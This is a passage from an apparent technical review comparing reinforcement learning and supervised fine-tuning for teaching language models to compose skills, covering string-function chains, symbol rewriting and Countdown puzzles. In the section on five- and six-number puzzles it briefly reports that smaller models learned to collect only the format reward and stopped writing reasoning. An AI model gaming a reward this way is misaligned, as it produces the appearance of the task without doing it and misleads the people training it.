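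RFT probably did not fail for lack of data or updates. The RL curves cover about 600 updates, each using 16 solutions to each of 16 questions, for a total of about 154,000 solutions. If RFT followed the first-stage procedure throughout, each round drew 500,000 solutions, of which perhaps 75,000 were correct. One pass over the correct ones takes nearly 600 updates, about as many as the whole RL run, at 20 times the learning rate. Too much training on each batch of old solutions may have hurt RFT, but the study did not vary the learning rate to test this.

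*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) isolates the treatment of failures much better, using the symbol-rewriting experiment mentioned earlier. GRPO and RFT used the same questions, group size, batch size, optimiser and drift penalty, but RFT discarded the failed solutions and ran an ordinary supervised update on the rest. Discarding the failures is therefore the most likely reason that RFT stalled on this task.

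The team also derived why failures matter. Take any feature of a solution, such as skipping a function. In a group of G solutions with n correct, let k⁺ be the number of correct solutions with the feature and k⁻ the number of wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping and the drift penalty, GRPO pushes the feature up or down according to the sign of

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

The feature becomes more likely only if it is more common among the successes than among the failures. RFT has no term for failures, so it reinforces whatever the successful solutions contain, including mistakes that happened not to prevent success.

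String functions allow many harmless mistakes. For example, skipping a step that removes vowels changes nothing if the string has none. Suppose a model skips this step in 12 of 16 solutions to each question, and half of its solutions go wrong for unrelated reasons. On a question where the step changes nothing, eight solutions succeed and eight fail, and six in each group skipped the step. The expression is 6/8 − 6/8 = 0, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages skipping. On a question where the step matters, neither of the two successful solutions skipped it, but 12 of the 14 failed ones did. The expression is 0 − 12/14, or about −0.86, so GRPO strongly discourages skipping. RFT would collect ten correct solutions from the two questions, and six of them would contain the mistake.

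RFT would still help in this example, because the share of solutions that skip the step would fall from 75% to 60% and then further in later rounds. The harmless mistakes therefore explain slow progress better than they explain a run that nearly stops improving after one round. The policy gradient also implies that RFT on fresh solutions moves the model in the same direction as RL when samples are unlimited and updates are very small. The two methods must therefore diverge because training departs from these conditions. In the string experiment, the departures include outdated solutions, large updates and the omission of failed solutions.

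Abdulsalam's team could count the harmful habits in the symbol-rewriting task, where a model had to reduce a word to a single symbol by applying rules such as replacing nd with q. The reward checked that each written line connected to the next and that the last symbol was right, but not that each rewrite followed a rule. RFT kept producing many rewrites that broke the rules. RL produced fewer, and more of its shortcuts were valid combinations of several rules. RFT tried plenty of shortcuts, so a lack of exploration cannot have held it back.

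Both studies compare RL with imitation of the model's own solutions. Neither tests the usual form of SFT, which would train the model on another source's correct worked solutions to composed problems. That would probably have worked better than imitating the model's own solutions, at least at the depths covered in training. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the SFT stage that helped RL on chains of these same functions used stitched-together solutions, only 77% of which were correct.

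### Transfer to a different task

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability to compose would carry over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A puzzle's level is how many numbers the player is given. The team fine-tuned one model on the basic skills of both tasks and gave it no RL on Countdown.

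At level 3, this model scored about 17%. RL on single string functions raised the score to about 20%, and RL on a mixture of single functions and depth-2 combinations raised it to 35%. At level 4, the model trained on the mixture reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model with the same RL on strings but no training in Countdown's basic skills failed completely, so the string training could help a model use arithmetic skills but could not replace training in them.

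The model may have carried over something less specific than a skill of composition. The main change on the string problems was that it no longer answered before dealing with every function. A general habit of continuing until every part of a problem is used would also help in Countdown, where the answer has to combine all the numbers. An error analysis of the Countdown answers could distinguish this habit from a skill of composition. We also can't tell from an accuracy score which arrangements of operations the model could build, which Park and colleagues study by tracking the shapes of Countdown solutions.

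### Does RL only re-rank what the model could already do?

The string experiments were partly a response to an argument that RL teaches models nothing new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before RL than after it.

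On AIME24, a set of competition problems, Yue's team found that the original model could solve nearly every problem the trained model solved. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read many of the solutions to the hardest problems and found that the original model had usually written at least one with sound reasoning. The team concluded that current RL methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and sometimes reduce the range of problems they can solve.

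SFT did extend that range in one of the same comparisons. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the long written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than the original at every k. This is the opposite of the usual claim about SFT and RL, and the source of the solutions explains the difference. A stronger teacher can supply reasoning that the student would almost never produce, while RL and RFT must start from what the student produces itself.

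Yuan and colleagues reply that such benchmarks leave a strong starting model little to learn and, because they mix many skills, can mask an improvement in one of them. They measured pass@k separately at each depth, with up to 1,024 attempts. At depths 1 and 2, the gap between the RL-trained model and the first-stage model shrank as k grew, as Yue's team had found, but at depths 3 to 6 it widened. At depth 5, it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. The model given RL on single functions performed much like the first-stage model at almost every depth.

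This is good evidence that RL made previously impractical problems practical to solve, but the widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a solution has a 0.01% chance per attempt before RL and a 1% chance afterwards. The gap in pass@k is 1 point with one attempt, about 47 points with 64 and about 90 with 1,024. With 100,000 attempts it disappears, because the original model also succeeds almost every time. Re-ranking very rare solutions therefore widens the gap at first and shrinks it later, and a test that stops at 1,024 attempts may show only the widening. Yuan's team chose about 1,000 attempts as a practical limit.

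The disagreement is then partly about what counts as already having an ability. By Yue's measure, the first-stage model had very little ability to solve depth-5 problems, so the string results are an exception to the pattern in the benchmarks. But RL could reinforce correct depth-2 solutions only once they appeared among the model's own samples. The held-out functions provide evidence that pass@k alone cannot, because RL had never rewarded any answer involving them. It therefore could not have succeeded on them by promoting particular answers and must have promoted a procedure, probably applying the next function to the result of the last one.

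Abdulsalam and colleagues object that the procedure might come from pretraining. Llama was pretrained on an enormous amount of code, which is full of nested function calls, so it could have already learned the procedure that RL then brought out. They also object that the string task tests direct input-output prediction and not extended reasoning, but this seems mistaken, since the models wrote out their steps.

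To remove the uncertainty about pretraining, Abdulsalam's team trained a small model from scratch on single rewriting steps. On the two hardest levels of the test, this model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while RL made problems at these levels solvable within 16 attempts. The result still depended on the pretraining data. RL taught useful shortcuts when the data often contained several reducing steps in a row, but did much worse when the data had a similar proportion of reducing steps with fewer in succession. RL seems to have built longer procedures from the short runs of reducing steps.

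In the team's test on Boolean circuits, Qwen3-4B built on what it had learned only to a limited extent. RL taught it to simplify expressions such as X xor (Y xor Y) to X, where the part in brackets is always false. In 7 of 9 cases, the model then applied the same idea to X or (Y xor Y), which neither the SFT examples nor the RL problems had required. It failed to simplify (X and Y) or X to X, which works for a different reason, in all 11 cases.

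Two later studies suggest that the starting depth also matters. Yuan's team began RL at depth 2, where the first-stage model already sometimes succeeded. *Compositional Self-Improvement* used the same functions with a smaller model and began at depth 5. The model never sampled a correct answer, even with twice the usual number of tokens, so it learned nothing. The failed RL runs in *Select and Improve* began with problems of three to five parts, and two-part problems might have given them enough early successes to learn from. Starting depth would not explain every negative result, however. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* reports that RL on grid programs preserved the compositional ability that SFT had taught but did not extend it to greater depths.

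## String functions with varied wiring: how reward separates skills learned together

Yuan and colleagues taught their model each string function separately before asking for combinations. Worked solutions in mathematics or programming rarely separate skills this way. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case by fine-tuning a model on solutions in which the same functions appeared only inside three-step compositions. They then tested whether RL helped the model use each function alone and in new combinations. They also give the most explicit theory of why supervised fine-tuning and RL differ.

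### Operations and the wiring between them

In the theory, a skill is an operation, here one string function, and routing determines which earlier results a step receives. In a plain chain, each function works on the output of the one before it, but other wirings are possible.

Suppose the input is "tone". The first function removes the vowels (tn), the second doubles every letter of that result (ttnn), and the third reverses its input. The answer is nntt if the third function receives the second result, nt if it receives the first, and nnttnt if it receives both joined together (tnttnn). The functions are the same in each case, so a model that knows all three can still fail by passing the wrong string to the last one.

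Kong's team took 24 of Yuan's string functions and added ten routing patterns. Each problem shows the functions and their wiring as a line of code, such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), without the functions' definitions. The experiment used the same base model as Yuan's, and again sampled ten solutions per problem for SFT and 16 rollouts per problem for RL. A test composition counted as unseen if its particular sequence of functions and wiring appeared in neither stage.

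### What worked solutions leave open

A problem may have many valid solutions, of which a dataset contains only a few kinds. Let s be the probability that a solution drawn from the true distribution of valid solutions is of a kind the dataset contains. The dataset would be the same if those kinds were the only valid ones and each were 1/s times as common, so that their probabilities added up to 1. Nobody can therefore tell from the data whether other valid solutions exist.

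To measure how different they are, add up the absolute differences in probability over all solutions. The visible solutions rise from a total of s to 1, which contributes 1 − s. The hidden ones fall from 1 − s to 0, which contributes another 1 − s. Averaged over problems, the distance is

2 · E[1 − s]

If a problem has four equally common solutions and the dataset contains one, s is 0.25 and the distance is 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. Collecting more examples of that solution does not reduce the distance.

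The hidden solutions matter most when they contain the only evidence that two steps are separate. Kong's team illustrates this with the equations x + 2y = 11 and x − y = 2. One solution writes the system, isolates x = y + 2 and substitutes it into the other equation. If every example does this, a learner could treat "write the system, then substitute" as a single routine. An example that writes the same system and then subtracts one equation from the other shows that writing the system is a step of its own. Without such variation, the two steps always appear together, so comparing solutions can't show what each step contributes.

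By this argument, SFT would struggle less with a broader dataset. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve tasks outside mathematics. RL raised the score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse than RL. SFT came close to RL when given as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It matched RL when given as many solutions as there were RL rollouts, about 138,000, even though some 98,000 of these had wrong answers.

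Hou's team used a language model to label the methods in the solutions and found that the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. The fine-tuned models used those rare methods more often on two of the outside tasks. This fits the idea of hidden support, although larger datasets also differ in other ways. Some of the SFT data came from the RL-trained model, so the fine-tuned models may have learned methods that RL had already found.

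The argument also concerns what can be proved from data, which is different from what a network will learn. A network trained on one kind of solution still gives some probability to others and may generalise correctly. Matsutani and colleagues trained models on one-operation steps, with a single solution format for each problem, and the models still solved chains far longer than their training examples.

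### How rewarded rollouts bring out a hidden step

RL can help because the model's own rollouts vary. Let E be some event in a rollout, such as applying the right function to the right intermediate string. Let p be the share of rollouts that contain E, a the success rate with E, b the success rate without it, and Δ = a − b. The overall success rate is

Pr(correct) = pa + (1 − p)b

By Bayes' rule, the share of correct rollouts that contain E is pa / Pr(correct). Subtracting p and simplifying gives

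Pr(E | correct) − p = p(1 − p)Δ / Pr(correct)

Kong's team calls this enrichment. If E makes success more likely, it is more common among the rewarded rollouts than among all rollouts.

Suppose 5% of rollouts contain E, and the model succeeds 60% of the time with it and 5% without it. The overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.75%. The enrichment is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.55 / 0.0775, or about 34 percentage points, so E appears in about 39% of the rewarded rollouts. If the model then sampled E at that rate, E would appear in 88% of the next batch of rewarded rollouts and 99% of the batch after that. Each round multiplies the odds of E by a/b, which is 12 here. Real training moves in the same direction but in much smaller steps. The formula also gives the result for lucky guesses in the arithmetic chains, where a correct ending in 1% of rollouts made up about 19% of the correct answers.

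Everything depends on p. The table keeps the same success rates and changes only how often E occurs.

| Share of all rollouts with E | Share of rewarded rollouts with E | Chance that 16 rollouts include E at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 39% | 56% |
| 50% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The formula gives zero at p = 0, whatever the value of Δ, because RL cannot reward something that never happens. It also gives zero if Δ = 0, so reward does not favour either of two equally successful ways of writing a solution.

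Small values of p can behave like zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025) that a solution with a probability far below 1/n will rarely turn up in n samples. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue controlled everything their models had seen, and similarly found that the models needed at least a little exposure to rare contexts in pretraining to generalise to them. Adding a training stage between pretraining and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks, with the same amount of computation.

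An event can also be common on easy problems even if it almost never happens on hard ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on the three easier levels of their symbol-rewriting task, where 60% of the training problems were short enough to solve without shortcuts. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 updates and overtook single-step rewrites by about 12,500. The model then used them on the two hardest levels, where the pretrained model had never succeeded. Because the same parameters handle every problem, reward on easy problems can raise p on hard ones.

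The formula does not explain why RL often beats RFT. It describes the make-up of the correct rollouts, and RFT trains on these same rollouts, so it benefits from enrichment too. RL's advantage must have other causes, such as GRPO's use of failed rollouts.

RL can enrich hidden solutions without recovering all of them, because the reward favours success and a model can succeed with only a few kinds of solution. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Yuan's team used, on the same starting model and dataset. With 256 attempts per question, SFT maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On the Minerva problems, DAPO scored higher than SFT with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%) but much lower with 256 (55.2% against 66.9%).

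### When the parts can be identified and recombined

The theory's main theorem concerns someone who knows the exact distribution of solutions to each problem and wants to work out the hidden choices of skills and routing behind them. Kong's team prove that this person can recover the choices and their connections, apart from what to call them, if several conditions hold. The most important are roughly these:

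- Each hidden choice leaves at least one clue in the text that depends on no other hidden choice.
- Different choices lead to visibly different text.
- Only some combinations of steps are valid. In 58 + 67, for example, once 8 + 7 = 15 is known, the solver has to write 5 and carry 1.
- No two hidden choices have exactly the same connections.
- Statistical patterns in the text come from the hidden structure and not from coincidence.

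The proof relies on bottlenecks to recover hidden choices. Suppose a clue can take ten forms but reflects a choice among only three options. A table of how often each form occurs with each continuation has ten rows, but every row is a mixture of the same three patterns, which reveals the three-way choice. Repeating the procedure on the recovered choices uncovers the level above them.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that solutions come from reusable modules arranged in layers, and it requires the exact distribution, which no finite dataset provides. It does not establish whether gradient descent on a transformer would find the modules, and it does not cover SFT or RL. An earlier abstract, on the ICML conference's page for *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, claims that RL's exploration provides "sufficient coverage" to identify the structure. The current version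 claims only that RL brings out useful events when rollouts reach them and reward favours them.

A second theorem covers new combinations. It requires a "local witness" for every part of the new solution, meaning that each group of directly connected choices must have occurred together in at least one training problem. For a chain such as f₄(f₂(f₁(x))), this seems to mean that training must have included f₂ applied to the output of f₁, and f₄ applied to the output of f₂, though not necessarily in the same problem. The proof builds the new solution layer by layer from these pieces, but it assumes that the model has already learned them correctly, which is most of the difficulty.

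How much this condition explains depends on how narrowly a "piece" is defined. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, RL taught a model to combine functions that had never appeared in any training composition. If a piece is a particular pair of functions, those combinations had no witnesses, so the theorem does not cover the model's success on them. If a piece is just one function receiving another's output, nearly every plain chain has witnesses after a few examples, and the condition rules out very little.

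### Training only on three-step solutions

In the first experiment, SFT and RL both trained only on compositions of depth 3. RL raised accuracy on single functions by 43.7 percentage points over SFT, although the model had never practised any function alone. On unseen compositions, the average gain was 40.3 points across the tested depths, up to 8. The gain on compositions seen in training was much smaller.

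Kong's team takes the gain on single functions as evidence that RL separated skills that SFT had taught together. But the SFT model may have known each function and tended to write three steps whatever the question, much as the arithmetic models kept working in pairs. In that case, RL would have made the solution length more flexible. The single-function score cannot distinguish these explanations, but the SFT model's wrong answers might. Extra steps would suggest a habit, while a wrong transformation would suggest that the model had not learned to use that function separately.

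The team then started from the same SFT model and ran 300 steps of RL on either single functions or depth-3 compositions. They tested both models on unseen depth-4 compositions.

| Training | Accuracy at depth 4 |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 4.8% |
| SFT, then RL on single functions | 14.8% |
| SFT, then RL on depth-3 compositions | 42.6% |

This agrees with Yuan's finding that RL on single functions does little to improve composition. It also extends that finding, because this model had already seen compositions during SFT and still gained much more from practising them under RL.

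In SFT too, a model trained on solutions to compositions of depths 2 and 3 generalised better than one trained on single functions, even when tested on single functions. One plausible reason is that each example offers more practice, since a depth-3 solution applies functions three times and the later applications act on longer and more varied strings.

### Removing functions and routes from RL

To test whether the model has to practise each skill during RL, the team removed eight of the 24 functions from the RL problems but kept them in the SFT data. Accuracy on compositions that used those functions fell at every depth tested, from 1 to 4. Putting the functions back as single-function RL problems helped only partly, and did little for the deeper compositions. Putting them back inside compositions recovered much of the lost accuracy. Adding the single-function problems to the SFT data instead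 made almost no difference.

This is hard to reconcile fully with Yuan's result, in which RL on one group of functions taught the model to combine a different group that it had learned singly. The two results may differ partly in degree, since accuracy in Yuan's experiment also fell quickly with depth. The models also began RL with different training. Yuan's had been trained on each function separately, while Kong's had seen the functions only inside depth-3 solutions. Kong's model may therefore have needed RL to learn what the removed functions did on their own. That would explain the initial loss better than it explains why single-function practice during RL failed to repair it.

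Routing gave similar results. The team removed one routing pattern from the RL problems and tested unseen compositions of depths 3 and 4 that needed it. Accuracy fell, but adding compositions with the pattern back to the RL problems largely restored it. Shallower compositions worked better than deeper ones, probably because the model has fewer other things to get right, so the reward depends more directly on whether it followed the route. This corresponds to a larger Δ in the enrichment formula.

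### Pairing the data for the two stages

If RL helps by finding what SFT left out, RL training should use different compositions from those in the SFT data. Kong's team compared four arrangements at depth 3: the SFT compositions included all the RL ones, the RL compositions included all the SFT ones, the two sets partly overlapped, or they had nothing in common. The arrangement hardly affected accuracy on compositions seen in training. On unseen compositions, the model did best when the sets had nothing in common and worst when the SFT set included all the RL compositions.

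The curves average two training runs for each arrangement, and the order stayed the same when the team extended RL to 1,000 steps. In a depth-2 version of the experiment, it also stayed the same when the team changed the sampling temperature, number of rollouts and drift penalties. The result therefore seems reliable within this task.

Its explanation is less certain. If the four arrangements used sets of similar size, the one without overlap also gave the model the most distinct compositions over the two stages. That variety alone could have helped, regardless of the training method. Training a model with SFT alone on all the compositions from both stages would test this.

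The advice to keep the sets apart has a limit, because SFT still has to introduce every skill. The team left four functions out of the SFT data but included them in RL. These are the results on unseen compositions:

| SFT data | Depth 2 after SFT | Depth 2 after RL | Depth 3 after SFT | Depth 3 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 30% | 67% | 22% | 55% |
| Four functions missing | 24% | 52% | 15% | 36% |

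The size of the drop suggests that RL barely taught the missing functions. If test problems draw evenly from all 24 functions, about 31% of depth-2 chains and 42% of depth-3 chains contain at least one of the four missing ones. A model that failed all of these chains and did as well as before on the rest would score about 46% and 32%, slightly below the actual 52% and 36%. The formula predicts such poor learning when p is close to zero. A model that has never seen a function's definition or an example of its use will rarely guess its output, so it earns almost no reward to learn from.

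Developers of large models follow a similar recipe. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team first fine-tuned its flagship models on a small set of long solutions, keeping this stage short to leave room for RL to improve them. For RL, the team chose 3,995 problems that it had not used in the first stage, that the fine-tuned model could learn from, and that were otherwise as hard as possible. The requirement that the model could learn from the problems corresponds to p > 0 in the formula. The largest model's score on AIME24 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 RL steps. The recipe is therefore workable, but the report does not compare it with RL on overlapping problems, so it is unclear whether using separate problems caused the gain.

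### How closely the experiments test the theorems

The experiments fit the theory but do not test its main parts directly. The result on hidden support concerns problems with several valid solutions. In the string task, the functions and their order fix nearly all the intermediate strings, so correct solutions to the same problem differ mostly in wording. The team also kept up to ten solutions per problem rather than just one. The experiments varied which problems the model saw, and the distance 2 · E[1 − s] does not measure that. The team did measure a distance of this kind in a toy task with binary outputs, where the RL model ended up closer to the known target distribution than the SFT model.

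The hidden choices were also largely visible in the prompts, which name the functions and spell out the wiring. The model therefore has to carry out a given plan. In a mathematics problem it would have to choose the plan, which is the situation the identification theorem describes. The string experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a model can execute skills and routes reliably than of whether it can discover which ones a problem needs.

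Enrichment would be easy to test by choosing an event, counting it in all rollouts and in correct ones, and comparing the difference with the formula. Kong's team reports final accuracy instead. Abdulsalam and colleagues come closer, because they could check every step. After RL on their Boolean circuit task, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at each of four levels too long for ordinary solutions, and every one of those solutions contained at least one valid shortcut. Before RL, the model had used none of the shortcuts that its SFT examples left out. This links the gain to particular events, but the study does not track how often they occur, which testing the formula would require.

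The local-witness condition could also be tested more directly by comparing accuracy on unseen compositions whose connected pairs of functions all appeared in training with accuracy on the rest. The experiments that removed functions suggest that accuracy depends on these pairs, but removing a function takes away practice with the function itself as well as with its pairings.

### Signs of the same pattern in released models

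Kong's team also looked for recombination in two released models, treating Qwen3-4B as an SFT model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 as an RL model. Both solved 643 mathematics problems, ranging from school word problems to competition problems. A strong language model listed the mathematical skills in the solutions and rewrote each solution as a sequence of those skills. The team then counted the short runs of skills in these sequences. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 used a greater variety of runs of two and three skills, while Qwen3-4B relied relatively more on longer runs. The team interprets this as a shift from fixed templates towards flexible recombination.

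The labels make this comparison weak. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* says the team trained its smaller models largely by distillation, teaching them to reproduce the output probabilities of larger models. Those larger models had gone through RL, so Qwen3-4B is not a clean example of SFT. Qwen's page for the later model lists its training only as "Pretraining & Post-training" and does not mention RL. It also says that the model thinks at greater length, and longer solutions would normally contain more distinct short runs of skills even if the model were no more flexible. It would be much more informative to compare solutions of equal length from two models that shared a starting point and differed only in the training method.

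The team also studied Google's Gemma-2-2b-it using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. A causal analysis of these features on mathematics problems produced a graph in which some nodes resembled operations and others resembled choices of what to do next. This is suggestive evidence that skills and routing exist inside a real model, but the division between them rests on the team's interpretation of the features. The analysis also did not compare SFT with RL.

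## Countdown puzzles: longer problems and new solution shapes

Yuan's string-trained models also improved on Countdown, a number puzzle in which a model has to find a plan itself rather than just carry out a given one, as in the string problems. Park and colleagues trained models with RL on small Countdown puzzles and sorted the answers by how their operations fit together. This let them test separately whether the models solved larger puzzles and whether they used arrangements of operations that were left out of training.

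### From an answer to a pattern

An answer to a Countdown puzzle must use each of the given numbers once. For 8, 2, 9 and 3 with the target 14, one answer is 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3. Any such expression can be drawn as a tree whose root is the operation performed last, here the addition. One branch holds the 8, and the other holds (2 × 9) ÷ 3, which branches again.

The team converts each tree to a standard form, removing unnecessary brackets and putting the larger branch of a sum or product on the left, so that answers differing only in layout count as one. Replacing the numbers with letters gives the pattern A × B ÷ C + D. Its shape is [3] + [1], which is left-heavy because three numbers are to the left of the root and one is to the right. A balanced four-number pattern has two numbers on each side, and a right-heavy one has three on the right. There are 18 patterns for three numbers, 96 for four,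 558 for five and 3,494 for six.

Only subtraction and division can be the root of a right-heavy pattern, because swapping their branches would change the result. One example is A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), which makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8: 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3) = 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24.

### Why the team rebalanced the puzzles

Countdown datasets usually come from a program that picks a random expression tree, random operations and random numbers, then keeps the puzzle if the result is a whole number from 1 to 99. This overproduces easy patterns. The program can write a sum of four given numbers in 120 ways, but A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) in only one. Sums and differences of two random numbers fall in the allowed range about half the time, but products and quotients do so only about 5% of the time. In 10,000 puzzles from one existing dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns with three or four numbers solved none of the puzzles.

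A model's score on such data mostly reflects addition and subtraction, and a pattern that looks hard may just be rare. Park's team therefore chose each pattern first and then drew numbers to fit it, aiming for 4,000 puzzles per pattern. Fifteen patterns did not reach that number (A × B × C × D had only 188 puzzles, since the product of four numbers rarely stays below 100), but leaving them out of the analysis did not change the order of difficulty. Balancing also seems to help training, since a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the older data never learned most four-number patterns reliably.

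### Five and six numbers

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. A rollout received a reward of 0.1 for putting its answer in the right format and another 0.9 if the answer was correct. The two smaller models often learned to get only the format reward and stopped writing any reasoning. Sampling more rollouts per question early in training got most runs past this stage, and the team discarded the unstable runs.

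Training used puzzles with three and four numbers. The table shows results on larger puzzles, with 32 attempts at each. Pass@32 before RL is in brackets.

| Model size | Pass@32, five numbers | Average accuracy, five numbers | Pass@32, six numbers | Average accuracy, six numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% (2%) | 36% | 41% (1%) | 10% |
| 3 billion | 68% (3%) | 39% | 45% (0%) | 18% |
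| 7 billion | 75% (8%) | 46% | 45% (2%) | 17% |

The figures for the largest model come from its best checkpoint because its performance later declined. By the end of training, its pass@32 on five-number puzzles had fallen to 61%.

Faster guessing cannot explain these gains, because five numbers allow up to 66,960 distinct expressions and six allow about 2.5 million. The pattern of successes also changed. Before RL, pass@32 was close to what independent guesses would give if every puzzle were equally likely to be solved. After RL, the smallest model succeeded on 36% of attempts at five-number puzzles. If its chance were the same on every puzzle, pass@32 would be near 100%, but it was only 68%, and the model solved 13% of the puzzles on all 32 attempts. It had evidently become reliable on some puzzles while almost never solving others.

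The 1.5-billion-parameter model used nearly every five-number pattern at least once in its answers, but it used far fewer reliably. Every five-number pattern is new to a model trained on three and four numbers, so this test of length also involves new combinations. However, a model can combine two of the five numbers to get a four-number puzzle, and then continue as it did in training. Other tasks may not allow this. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* that models planning shortest paths coped well with unfamiliar maps but consistently failed on longer routes, even with extra computation at test time.

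### A pattern left out of training

To test composition without making the puzzles larger, Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with 14 related four-number patterns. Six of these contain it directly, such as A ÷ (B ÷ C + D). The other eight reduce to it once two numbers are combined, as (A + B) ÷ C + D does.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to produce the missing patterns anyway, first A ÷ B + C and then the four-number versions. It could still practise on similar patterns, including A ÷ B − C and A × B + C. In a harder test, the team trained on a random half of all the patterns. More than 95% of the patterns still appeared in the final model's answers, and the smallest model solved 82% of four-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

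The held-out pattern may not have been fully removed from RL training, because the reward accepts any expression that reaches the target, whatever its pattern. The numbers 8, 1 and 5 with the target 13 make an A × B + C puzzle (8 × 1 + 5), but 8 ÷ 1 + 5 also solves it. Under the dataset's limits, about 46% of possible A × B + C puzzles have 1 as a factor. Unless the team also screened the remaining puzzles for alternative solutions, RL could have rewarded the held-out pattern fairly often. Dividing by 1 is poor practice for finding 12 ÷ 3 + 5, so this probably does not explain the whole result, but it makes "unseen" a looser term here than in the string experiments.

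### A new skill, or knowing when to use an old one?

The untrained models could already write the held-out patterns, though rarely for the puzzles those patterns solved. Writing them at all is unsurprising, because three numbers allow at most 108 distinct expressions and the models typically tried several per attempt. RL made the models better at matching patterns to puzzles, which could count as a new skill or as learning when to use an old one.

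*Select and Improve* is a clear example of a model learning when to use a skill it already has. The study fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic problems that gave a starting value and a series of operations and asked for the result, or gave the result and asked for the starting value. The solutions worked either forwards or backwards, and each method suited one kind of problem. A model that had seen both methods, assigned at random, solved 47% of longer problems. After RL it solved 95.7%, mainly because it had learned which method to use for which problem. It learned this within about 40 training steps and kept getting better at carrying out each method after that. With RL, models that had seen only one method did not improve on the kind of problem that method did not suit.

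In that task, the wording of the question shows which method to use, but Countdown puzzles contain no such clue. To see that 12, 3 and 5 make 9 through the pattern A ÷ B + C, a model has to notice that 9 − 5 and 12 ÷ 3 both equal 4. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right pattern, so learning when to use it is a substantial skill.

The symbol-rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues gives stronger evidence than Countdown that a model learned something new. Their model, pretrained only on single-rule steps, learned shortcuts such as rewriting bae as a in one line, which combines two rules (ae becomes c, then bc becomes a). By the end of RL, most of the shortcuts it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of procedures. In Countdown, only the search for an expression could be new in a comparable way, and a count of patterns shows the result of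 that search but not how the model conducted it. Park's team leaves open whether RL introduced new reasoning or brought out what was already there. The results seem to fit a middle position, in which the model gained most of its ability to find the right expression during RL, though the expressions themselves were not new.

### Balanced trees first, right-heavy trees last

The models learned some patterns much sooner and more reliably than others. The table shows each pattern's precision on four-number puzzles, meaning the share of its uses that gave a correct answer.

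| Shape | Subtraction at the root, 1.5 billion | Subtraction at the root, 7 billion | Division at the root, 1.5 billion | Division at the root, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 92% | 90% | 88% | 91% |
| Left-heavy | 81% | 84% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy | 73% | 86% | 61% | 80% |

Depth explains part of this order, since a balanced tree with four numbers is no deeper than a tree with three. But left-heavy and right-heavy trees are equally deep, so something else must cause the gap between them.

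Park's team proposes a "lookahead bottleneck". Because a model writes from left to right, in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) it has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has worked out the bracket. In a left-heavy expression such as 2 × 9 ÷ 3 + 8, the complicated part comes first, and the model can choose the last operation to suit that part's result. The order of difficulty also held on five-number puzzles, with a Qwen3 model, and when the team changed its standard form to put the larger branch on the right.

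The team calls the bottleneck fundamental, which seems too strong. The gap between left-heavy and right-heavy division shrinks from 16 percentage points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest, and for subtraction the largest model does slightly better on right-heavy patterns. A model that writes from left to right can also start with the innermost operation. In its chain of thought, it could first write 8 ÷ 3, subtract that from 3, and then divide 8 by the result. The bottleneck applies mainly to models that propose whole expressions and check them afterwards.

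### Supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzles

The team also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with SFT. One version of the examples gave only a correct expression. The other put several random wrong expressions before the correct one, each labelled incorrect, as a kind of chain of thought. This is pass@32 for each training method:

| Training | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
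|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 2% |
| SFT, answer only | 92% | 82% | 33% |
| SFT, random wrong attempts first | 59% | 25% | 4% |
| GRPO | 100% | 94% | 68% |

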